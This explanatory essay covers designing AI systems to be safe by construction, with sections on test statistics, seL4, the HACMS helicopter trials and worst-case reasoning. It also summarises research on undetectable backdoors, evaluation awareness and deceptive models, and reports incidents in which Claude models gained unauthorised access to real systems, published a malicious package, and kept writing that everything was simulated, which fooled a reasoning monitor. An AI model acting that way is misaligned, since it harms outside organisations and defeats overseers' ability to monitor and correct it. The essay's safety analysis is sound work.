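# Robust-by-construction design for AI systems and worst-case safety guarantees

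## What it means to build safety in rather than test for it

An AI system is safe by construction when its design makes a stated class of failures impossible under stated assumptions. The idea comes from older branches of engineering, including aviation and computer security. In AI, it includes mathematical bounds on what a neural network can output, simple verified controllers that take over from complex ones, software agents whose permissions limit the damage they can do, and proofs about a whole system and its surroundings. These methods all aim to support claims about every situation in a specified set, including those an adversary would choose. More commonly, developers gain confidence in an AI system by running it many times, looking for failures and fixing those they find.

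Suppose a company uses two AI agents to handle its email and keeps a file of salaries on the same network. The first agent can open the file and has never leaked it in 10,000 tests, but it could still do so in a case the tests didn't cover. The second agent runs under an account that has no permission to read the file. It cannot leak the file, whatever anyone writes to it and however badly it reasons, as long as the permission system works and nobody has pasted the salaries into an email it can read. It also cannot answer a legitimate question about salaries, and most methods in the field involve some similar loss of usefulness.

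A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must never do or must always do. In this example, it is that the agent never sends out any part of the salary file. A *guarantee* is an argument or proof that the specification holds in every case the assumptions cover, and an *assumption* is a condition the argument relies on, such as a working permission system. An *adversary* is a person or program that tries to make the specification fail. A *threat model* describes the adversary's knowledge, abilities and goals, and the *adversary set* contains all the inputs or actions that the threat model allows. The *trusted base* consists of the parts that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the second agent, it includes the operating system's permission check but not the language model. This is the design's main attraction, because engineers can inspect a permission check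 far more thoroughly than a language model.

### Average, probability and maximum

People who call a system safe may be referring to any of three quantities. Let x be a situation the system encounters, D the distribution of situations in ordinary use, and L(x) the loss the system causes in x.

- The average loss is the expected value of L(x) when x comes from D.
- The probability of failure is the chance, again with x from D, that L(x) exceeds some tolerable level.
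- The maximum loss is the largest value of L(x) over a set S of situations.

Suppose an assistant handles payments correctly except on one request in ten million, when it wires away the company's entire $1 million balance. Its average loss is ten cents per request, and its maximum loss is $1 million. Better training that halves the error rate also halves the average loss, but the maximum is still $1 million. A bank limit of $500 per transfer caps the loss from any one transfer at $500, even if the assistant errs as often as before.

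The third quantity, the maximum, does not depend on D, so a bound on it holds however often each situation occurs, as long as every situation is in S. Testing mostly provides evidence about the first two quantities.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose each test run fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% standard rules out any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest p not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits this rule to Hanley and presents it,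 for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications.

For the first email agent, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the agent handles 50,000 emails a day, its record of no leaks is compatible with as many as 15 leaks a day.

Life-critical systems such as flight controls have to meet much stricter targets, down to about one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the general case in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A tester should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

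Repairing each bug as it turns up does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended the trend to the rate flight control requires and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.

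Redundancy cannot guarantee safety either, at least if the evidence for it is also experimental. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about once in several billion hours. If they share a weakness that makes two fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely not reveal it. An experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, provides some evidence for this concern. It ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and errors coincided far more often than independence predicts. The same concern applies to an AI system that uses several models to watch for malicious inputs, since those models may well share blind spots.

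Butler and Finelli's 1993 argument assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten units, because the systems were expensive hardware. That limit does not apply to an AI agent that works only with text and files. A million copies could log 3 billion hours in about four months, so the time required no longer rules out testing for purely digital systems. But somebody or something has to judge whether each run went wrong, and the runs must still meet the derivation's two assumptions, that they are independent and that they resemble real use.

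The second assumption fails more easily than it seems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that argues for quantitative safety guarantees, discusses a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. It concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, although that bound holds with only about 63% confidence, and the 95% bound is three in a million. The paper adds that even this inference no longer holds if human drivers learn to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars, because the car then faces situations it did not meet in testing.

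A language model may also be able to tell that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring it, gives two ways it can spoil a result: a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it covers, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. At the best layer, the classifier scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not whether the model acts on it. If a model does act on it, more test runs will not help, because they all sample how the model behaves under test rather than in deployment.

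### When an adversary picks the inputs

All of this assumes that situations are drawn from D, but an adversary can choose them. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves on one message in a trillion. That rate is negligible in ordinary use, and random testing will almost certainly miss the failure. But a person who finds such a message can send it a thousand times in an afternoon. The failure rate that matters is then the rate on the adversary's messages, which may be close to 100%, and a bound of 3/n on the failure rate under D does not limit it.

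Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail, suits this threat better because it searches for bad inputs instead of waiting for them. The worst failure it finds is a lower bound on the maximum loss, since the true worst case is at least that bad. A guarantee needs an upper bound, and a search that finds nothing worse provides one only if the searchers were at least as good as every future attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release. Users got around its safeguards within a day.

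In the extreme case, no efficient test can find the flaw. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let whoever trained a model change its output at will. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-back applications and finds the promised accuracy. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

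The first theorem applies to any classifier, when the bank can only submit inputs and read outputs. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The proof relies on the security of digital signatures. In the second result, the bank has every weight in the model and all the training data, and still cannot distinguish a backdoored model from a normally trained one. That result covers only certain simple models with a single hidden layer, and it assumes that certain other mathematical problems are hard.

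A corollary concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. A classifier can have an adversarial example for every input and still be indistinguishable from a robust one by any efficient algorithm. Someone who receives a finished model therefore cannot rely on inspection to guarantee its robustness. A guarantee is still possible if the honest training method supplies each model with a *certificate*, which is checkable evidence that the guarantee holds. A backdoored model cannot come with a valid certificate, so checking the certificate exposes the fraud.

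*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. Even an observer with unlimited computing power and all the weights has only a small chance of telling a backdoored model from a clean one. The networks must satisfy some conditions, chiefly a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input. Unlike the 2022 backdoor, this one makes the model treat very different inputs as nearly identical. A theoretical extension to language models exists, but Bogdanov and colleagues judge it far from practical.

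By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that an attacker who can influence only the labels of some training data cannot reach this level of secrecy. Any training procedure that installs a hidden trigger rule from labelled examples is also a way to learn that rule, so a defender who has the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by rerunning the procedure. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory. However, the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which a tester who only suspects a backdoor does not have. The theorem does not apply to the 2022 backdoors because their attacker controls more than labels.

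### Removing a fault without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for some tasks, a fault can be mitigated even if it is undetectable. The paper compares this approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen.

A simple example is a program that adds numbers modulo n and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user can still get reliable sums from it without finding out which inputs are faulty. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, runs the program to get x + u and y − u, and then runs it again to add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three runs involves a random number, so each goes wrong only about 15% of the time, whatever x and y are. All three are correct in more than half of the attempts, so the majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly correct.

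Goldwasser and colleagues applied this approach to machine-learning models that may contain backdoors. They check whatever they assume about the model, but they also assume that the correct answers for the task lie close to a function with a suitable mathematical structure, such as a linear function or a polynomial. That is a real restriction, and they call their evidence preliminary. Even so, their method provides safety by construction in a setting where testing provably fails. It replaces trust in an opaque model with an explicit assumption about something else, as safety by construction typically does.

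The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote both backdoor papers, have since founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their co-founder, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. In RESI's 2026 statement of purpose, "safe-by-design" means that researchers specify safety properties in advance and achieve them through mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before deployment. RESI calls testing, benchmarking and red-teaming "crucial for finding failures" but holds that they "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". It presents its own work as a complement to evaluation and to the training and monitoring of existing models.

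RESI's case that such a change is possible rests largely on precedent, mainly from cryptography but also from early aviation, where engineers repeatedly flew and fixed aircraft until they could model phenomena such as turbulence well enough to design against them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. These cases are encouraging, but bridge engineers knew what a collapse was, while much of what people fear from advanced AI has not been described as exactly. RESI itself describes the project as a bet, and at the time of its statement it had not yet settled the topics of its working groups.

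### The parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues divide a guarantee into a safety specification, a world model and a verifier that produces the proof or bound. When judging a guarantee, it also helps to check separately whether its assumptions hold and whether the system in use matches the one in the argument.

The specification comes first because a proof of the wrong statement is useless. Some safety goals are short, such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life", an example from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). Others are hard to state precisely. A rule that an AI system must never harm anyone, for instance, needs formal definitions of harm and causation. Designers can also leave things out of the specification. According to the same paper, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

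A world model describes how the system's actions affect what lies outside it. Without one, a specification can only constrain the system's outputs. It can require that the agent never send out part of the salary file, but not that no employee learn a colleague's salary, which could also happen through conversation. A careful world model is an *over-approximation*, meaning it includes every real possibility and some impossible ones, so that its errors are on the cautious side. For the email agent, the designer can assume that any incoming message may contain anything and that the language model may respond with any action its tools allow. This assumption is far more pessimistic than the truth, but it means the designer doesn't have to predict the language model's behavior.

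Opening the file requires a permission that the agent's account lacks, so no sequence of the agent's actions can open it. For harder systems, the argument may be a long machine-checked proof, or it may put an upper bound on the probability of a violation rather than rule one out. In every case, the argument depends on its assumptions. Here, the operating system must enforce permissions correctly, there must be no readable copy of the file elsewhere, and the agent must have no way to use another account.

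Finally, the deployed system has to match the one described in the proof. If an administrator later moves the agent to an account with wider access, the proof remains valid but no longer describes the running system. No proof about the design can detect that change, but a simple test can detect it by trying to open the file from the agent's account on the machine where the agent runs.

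## Design principles and the systems they come from

Most of the principles behind safety by construction come from chemical engineering and computer security, where designers learned to assume that equipment will fail or that someone will attack it. Each principle prevents certain failures if its assumptions hold, and each has drawbacks, usually fewer features, lower speed or more labour.

### Removing the hazard

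In 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough, England, leaked hot cyclohexane, which formed a vapour cloud and exploded. The plant held a large stock of this flammable liquid because each pass through the process converted only a little of it and the rest had to be recycled. In 1977 the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Dennis Hendershot, a process-safety specialist writing in the magazine CEP (2012), says the lecture's main proposal was that designers should eliminate hazards where they can before they turn to safety systems and procedures.

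In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz uses fire protection to explain the difference. A water spray works only if something turns it on and the valves open. Fire insulation doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. If the plant uses a material that doesn't burn, nobody has to remember to turn on a spray or replace insulation.

The 1984 leak at Bhopal, India, involved methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical that the plant made in one step and used in a later one. Storing it was convenient but not essential. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* estimates that if the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. The storage tank could release a hundred tons. Keeping only a small stock therefore limits how much can leak, however badly the operators or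 instruments perform.

The principle depends on the hazard being dispensable, and often it isn't. Petrol, for example, is useful because it burns. Hendershot warns that a change that reduces one hazard will affect others and may introduce new ones, so a process is "inherently safer" only with respect to a particular hazard. Even a cheaper and safer design can be hard to sell. Kletz describes a compact rotating distillation unit that could halve the cost of distillation equipment. Project managers mostly declined it, because that equipment was a small part of their budgets and an unforeseen problem could delay the whole plant.

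For the email agent and the salary file, removing the hazard means taking the file off the network. Withholding permission is a good guard, but the file is still on the network if the permission system fails. AI developers also face the petrol problem, because a model that can find software flaws to repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker.

### Allowing for errors in the argument

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. A bridge that can carry twice its maximum expected load has a safety reserve, and a train that stops when the driver lets go of a handle is designed to fail safely.

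Reserves and extra barriers protect against mistakes in the safety calculations, which no calculation can rule out. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson argues that the engineer should fit them anyway, since the analysis may be wrong, and having no lifeboats would then be disastrous. The Titanic's hull had sixteen compartments, of which four could flood without danger, and its builders supplied lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

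A proof that an AI system is safe is open to the same objection, because it may rest on a false assumption and the people who wrote it cannot reliably estimate how likely that is. A second barrier helps if it doesn't share the first one's weakness, a condition that Knight and Leveson's 27 program versions did not meet. But it requires extra equipment, which will look unnecessary whenever the first barrier works.

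### Limiting and checking access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contains the classic list of design principles for computer security. At the time, whenever testers tried to access information without authorisation, they succeeded, and nobody had a method for building large general-purpose systems without security flaws. The eight principles were meant as a substitute for such a method.

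*Least privilege* means that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. It prevents a faulty or hijacked program from doing damage unrelated to its task. It also shortens audits, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Applying the principle requires knowing in advance what the job needs, and it doesn't prevent misuse of the privileges that remain. For example, an agent that pays invoices must be able to move money, so it could still misuse that ability. The more open-ended an agent's work is, the more often tight permissions will block something legitimate.

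*Fail-safe defaults* means that access is refused unless a rule grants it. If an administrator makes a mistake in a list of permitted actions, some legitimate request will probably fail and somebody will complain, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, and in normal use nobody may notice. The principle removes failures caused by cases the designer forgot. It depends on refusals being harmless, which is true of a file server but not of an aircraft's controls. It also delays users somewhat each time they need a new permission.

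*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It prevents attackers from getting in through an unchecked route. It requires a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. Checking every access slows the system, so designers are tempted to reuse the results of earlier checks. Saltzer and Schroeder advised them to treat such shortcuts sceptically, because permissions may have changed in the meantime.

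*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation and simplicity had "failed to thrive". Neglecting complete mediation weakens least privilege, because tight permissions achieve little if some requests are never checked.

### Keeping the trusted base small

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be simple so that people could check the code line by line, which is only practical if there is little of it. This checking is necessary because ordinary users don't try to get at data improperly, so ordinary use does not expose errors in the mechanism that should block such attempts.

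Keeping the trusted base small makes it feasible to show that this critical part of the system is free of failures, assuming nothing outside the base can bypass it. A small base does not remove any failures by itself. The drawback is that everything else has to run outside the base and communicate with it through narrow channels. Dividing the system more finely strengthens isolation but adds communication overhead and requires more redesign.

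Saltzer and Schroeder added that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of its design, and that only keys and passwords should be secret. Designers who follow this rule can give reviewers, or hired attackers, everything they ask for.

### Separating instructions from data

In 2011 researchers led by Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed several ways to replace a car's software without touching the car. One used a song that played normally on a PC but took control when the car's CD player read it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) uses this case to show how an ordinary programming error, here the player's failure to treat the song only as data, can give an attacker control.

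A design that keeps instructions and data apart prevents input from being run as instructions, including in ways nobody has thought of yet. In conventional software, *memory-safe* programming languages provide much of this separation because they stop input from spilling into memory reserved for something else. This protection assumes that the language's own tools are correct and that no feature deliberately executes what it reads, as a spreadsheet does when it runs a macro. Developers therefore have to give up such features and rewrite older systems. The separation is even harder to achieve in language models, which receive their instructions and the documents they work on as one stream of text.

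### Writing the specification first

In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Edsger Dijkstra recommended developing a program and its correctness proof together, because testing cannot show that bugs are absent. A programmer who starts with the proof in mind can choose structures that are easy to reason about, rather than having to verify a finished program with whatever structure it has.

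Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman described a commercial version of this approach in *Correctness by Construction* (2002). Their company built a system that issued digital certificates for smart cards. The team wrote a formal specification first and checked each later step against the one before. The system had about 100,000 lines of code, and users reported four faults in its first year. This low fault rate is not a guarantee, because the team did not prove the whole program correct.

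Developing code and proof together removes errors where the program departs from its specification. It depends on the specification being right, and it takes much more skilled work before anything runs. Fisher and colleagues list this method, along with better automation, among the reasons why verifying useful software became feasible. On a 2011 computer, the best logic-solving program from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds.

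### The seL4 kernel

The best-known product of these ideas is seL4, a kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls every other program's access to memory and hardware, so an error in it can undo every other protection. seL4 is a *microkernel*, meaning it does as little as possible and leaves the rest to programs running on top of it. A program can use an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a *capability*, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and the permitted operations.

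In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues described a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They proved its *functional correctness*, which means that the C code does only what its abstract specification allows. This proof rules out crashes and many common kinds of exploitable bug, and it also establishes what the kernel will do in every situation.

Later proofs built on this work to establish security properties, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an overview of the work, describes the main ones. *Authority confinement* means that no component can gain more authority than the access policy predicts, so engineers can study a fixed policy instead of every state the running system might reach. *Integrity* means that no component can change data unless the policy allows it. *Confidentiality* means that no component can learn another's data without permission,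 though the proof does not cover *timing channels*, in which a program infers a secret from how long something takes.

The proof took a lot of work. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that maintains it, the verified part had 7,500 lines of C and the proof had 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years. Slides by NICTA (2009), the Australian research organisation where the team worked, break that down. The first C version took two weeks to write and two months to debug and test, verifying it took 12 person-years, and building the general tools took another 10. AI systems that write machine-checked proofs are now reducing the effort such projects require.

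The same slides give a rare direct comparison between testing and proof. Testing found 16 bugs, and verification found about 460 more: 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. A proof attempt can expose errors in the specification, but only those that get in the way of the proof.

To make the proof easier, the team also wrote the program in a restricted form of C, without features that are hard to reason about, and limited the points at which one kernel operation could interrupt another.

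### The helicopter test

From 2012 to 2017 the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether such methods could protect real vehicles. It assumed attackers had complete knowledge of a vehicle, including the source code, but no physical access. A red team first had six weeks with each unmodified vehicle and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team took over a small quadcopter in flight, and by 2013 it could have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, or sent the helicopter anywhere.

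The defenders rebuilt the quadcopter first, with about 80,000 lines of new high-assurance code. Fisher and colleagues report that the software was memory-safe, that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked valid authentication, and that any valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually affect its motors. The last result does not cover messages that a jammer blocks. The rebuilt version also lacked about a fifth of the original's satellite-navigation functions at that stage. The red team had another six weeks and the full source code but failed to break in over the air.

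Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. They started from the existing software on its mission computer, which handles the camera and communication with the ground. They first put all of this software in a virtual machine running on seL4, which added no security because everything was still in one compartment. They then split the software into separate compartments with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the parts that handled communication, cryptography and mission control in a memory-safe language. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities.

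For the second test, the red team again had all the code and documentation, and access to all external communication. It also started with *root access*, meaning full control, inside the camera compartment. This simulated an attack that had already succeeded against the weakest part. According to Quanta Magazine (2016), the team had six weeks and could neither break out of the compartment nor disrupt the helicopter's operation. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while under attack from the camera software and from a virus on a USB stick. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight, and that the pilot never touched the controls.

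Six weeks of failed attacks would be weak evidence on their own, as with any red-teaming. They are stronger evidence here because the design already gave a reason to expect the attacks to fail, and the test looked for assumptions that the engineers had missed. But the step from the kernel's theorems to the claim about the whole helicopter was an informal argument, not a proof.

The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), is also less triumphant than most accounts of the programme. It credits the defenders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. It also mentions a replay attack, in which an attacker resends a recorded message. A replayed message can be well formed and carry valid authentication, so a rule against unauthenticated messages does not necessarily stop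 it. The designer has to anticipate replay and specify protection against it.

DARPA later invited anyone at the DEF CON hacker convention to try to break into the HACMS technology, and Air Force Magazine reported that no one succeeded. Industrial use has been slower. A team at Collins Aerospace (2025) announced its initial integration of seL4 into software for controlling uncrewed aircraft missions.

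### What the proof took for granted

Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumed a correct compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware. There was reason to worry about the compiler, because in tests that the seL4 project cites, every compiler except CompCert produced wrong code for some programs. CompCert, which has its own correctness proof, produced none in about six years of computing time. The seL4 researchers later extended their proof to the machine code for one family of processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted on those processors.

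The seL4 proof still depended on assumptions about the hardware. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws in widely used processors that could let a program work out the contents of memory it had no permission to read. The proof remained valid, but it assumed a processor that kept such memory private, and many real processors did not. The confidentiality proof also excluded timing channels, through which these flaws leaked information.

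Neither flaw let a program change another program's memory, so the integrity result was not directly at risk. In practice, though, integrity can depend on confidentiality. The rebuilt vehicles accepted commands with valid authentication. If the camera software could read the secret keys on an affected chip, an attacker could in principle use those keys to forge commands, and the vehicle's software would accept the forged commands as its specification required.

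Engineers can also verify a processor's design, but the new proof will hold only if the factory built the chip as designed. Each extension brings more of the system under proof but still leaves a trusted base that the proof doesn't cover, so it is useful to ask how well people have checked that base.

### A network boundary that was missing

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which a false assumption about network isolation let Claude models gain unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos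 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The testers believed the environment was isolated and told the models so in the prompt, but nothing enforced the isolation. The prompt may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), covered three of the cases. The company found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August because its first search had missed some of the transcripts with internet access. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each exercise would probably have exposed the problem at once. A fail-safe default might also have exposed it. If the environment had started with no outside connections and gained only those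 that somebody added, a mistake would more likely have broken the exercise than opened it to the internet.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had been in place. It also faults the models, which tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Both judgements can be right, but designers can isolate test environments without waiting for better models. The isolation also has to be strong enough to contain the models. OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Isolation also doesn't help if testers choose not to use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model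 took unauthorised actions there too.

Anthropic then checked whether its newer monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. Those that block actions in real time caught them reliably. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this, which gave it the same weakness as the first barrier.

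## Choosing the worst case to design for

No guarantee covers every condition, so designers have to decide how bad a situation the system must withstand. That choice is the *design target*. The email agent's designer assumed that any incoming message might contain anything and that the language model might misuse every tool it had, but left out theft of the server, even though it was possible.

A critic can call almost any pessimistic target far-fetched. Whether that is a good objection depends on why the designer assumed the worst.

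### Reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, distinguished six reasons, because he thought AI safety researchers often ran them together.

The most straightforward reason to design for the worst case is that someone or something is optimising against the designer. Shlegeris imagines ten people looking for hidden traps in the actions that a hostile AI system proposes. Very few possible actions would be disastrous, but the system is searching for a disastrous one that the checkers will miss, and it will probably succeed. Anyone who calls such an action far-fetched has to show either that nothing is searching for it or that it is out of the searcher's reach. A guarantee, such as the one for the salary file, is an attempt to show the second.

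Sometimes most of the possible outcomes are bad even though nobody is seeking a bad one. Shlegeris's example is an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training can reach a deceptive model by more paths than it can reach a robustly aligned one. Training doesn't favor deceptive models, so the chance of getting one depends on how common they are among the models it might find. If half of those models were aligned, developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The right reply to someone who calls the bad outcome far-fetched is therefore to argue about what proportion of the possible outcomes are bad.

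These two reasons are easy to confuse, and Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had confused them. Suppose a test catches 99% of the deceptive models that training might produce. The test removes most of the risk, as long as nobody trains the model to pass it. But if a deceptive model is already running and choosing its strategy, blocking 99% of its strategies achieves little, because it will use one of the others.

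Designers may also assume the worst case so that their solution is general. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know that usually nobody does. The assumption is simple, and a method that works under it should also work when fewer messages are read. Whether the same holds for AI systems is a separate question. The best way to argue against a worst-case assumption is to show that it makes the problem impossible to solve.

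The choice of scenario also depends on where work does the most good. Shlegeris supposes that the chance p of a good outcome follows a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is progress on AI alignment minus the difficulty of the problem. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same small amount of progress raises p about 25 times as much in the middle. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, but someone who thinks disaster is likely should work on better ones, so this is sometimes a reason not to plan for the worst.

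Many small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team labelling an AI system's training data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 39%. A designer can therefore think any one of them unlikely and still think it worth preventing.

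The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. Shlegeris does not answer the critic on this point. The obvious reply is to compare earlier forecasts with what happened, but if those forecasts were too optimistic, that would support a wider safety margin in general rather than any particular scenario.

Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris also credits, proposed separating when to expect things to go badly from when to concentrate on cases where they do. A designer can therefore assume for simplicity that an attacker fully controls the language model without having to defend that as a prediction. The designer still has to show that a useful system can be built under that assumption.

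### Worst cases as a research method

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has argued for worst-case thinking both as a requirement for AI systems and as a way to do research. In *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance* (2018), he pointed out that a powerful system could do irreversible damage in a single failure, so good average performance on the training data is not enough. The system must also avoid failing too badly on unfamiliar inputs. This is a weaker demand than doing well on every input, which no learning method can promise. For example, a model may give a useless answer to a strange request, as long as it does not cause a catastrophe.

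In *My Research Methodology* (2021), Christiano described how he looks for training methods that would meet such a requirement. He takes a proposed method and tries to tell a plausible story, even an unlikely one, in which it produces a badly misaligned model, such as one that deliberately deceives its users. If he finds such a story, he changes the method and tries again.

ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) presents this as a game between a builder and a breaker. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. The builder wants to know whether the diamond is really there, and proposes training an extra component to answer such questions, using cases where people know the right answer. The breaker replies that the component might learn to say what a person watching the cameras would believe. Those answers fit all the training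 data, but they are wrong if a thief has tampered with the cameras in a way no person would notice.

The main advantage of this method is speed. The breaker can think of a story in minutes, while a real demonstration might need a model more capable than any that exists. But the method may reject proposals that would have worked in practice, since the breaker doesn't have to show that the bad outcome is probable. If a proposal survives, this shows only that nobody has thought of a bad story yet, so a guarantee would still require a proof. Red-teaming has the same weakness.

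### Ways of bounding the adversary

No system can withstand an adversary who can do anything, so every target needs a limit. Fields differ in what they choose to limit.

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker has a large but finite amount of computing power. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that a cipher can withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power only if its secret key is at least as long as everything it encrypts, and sharing such long keys is usually impractical. A common target is 128-bit security, which means that the best attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. This limit doesn't cover theft of the key, but it covers every method of computation, including those nobody has invented, provided that the underlying mathematical problem is as hard as people believe.

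*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, limits the worst case by the attacker's resources. It defines five security levels for the files that make up a trained model. A system at the lowest level can probably stop one capable person with a few days and $1,000. The middle level is for ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and the highest is for a state operation with a thousand experts, several years and $1 billion. Nobody can list everything that a thousand experts might try, so rating a system at a given level is a judgement, not a proof. But choosing a level does make a company state which attackers it is not prepared for. AI agents will change what $1 million buys an attacker, so the definitions will need updating.

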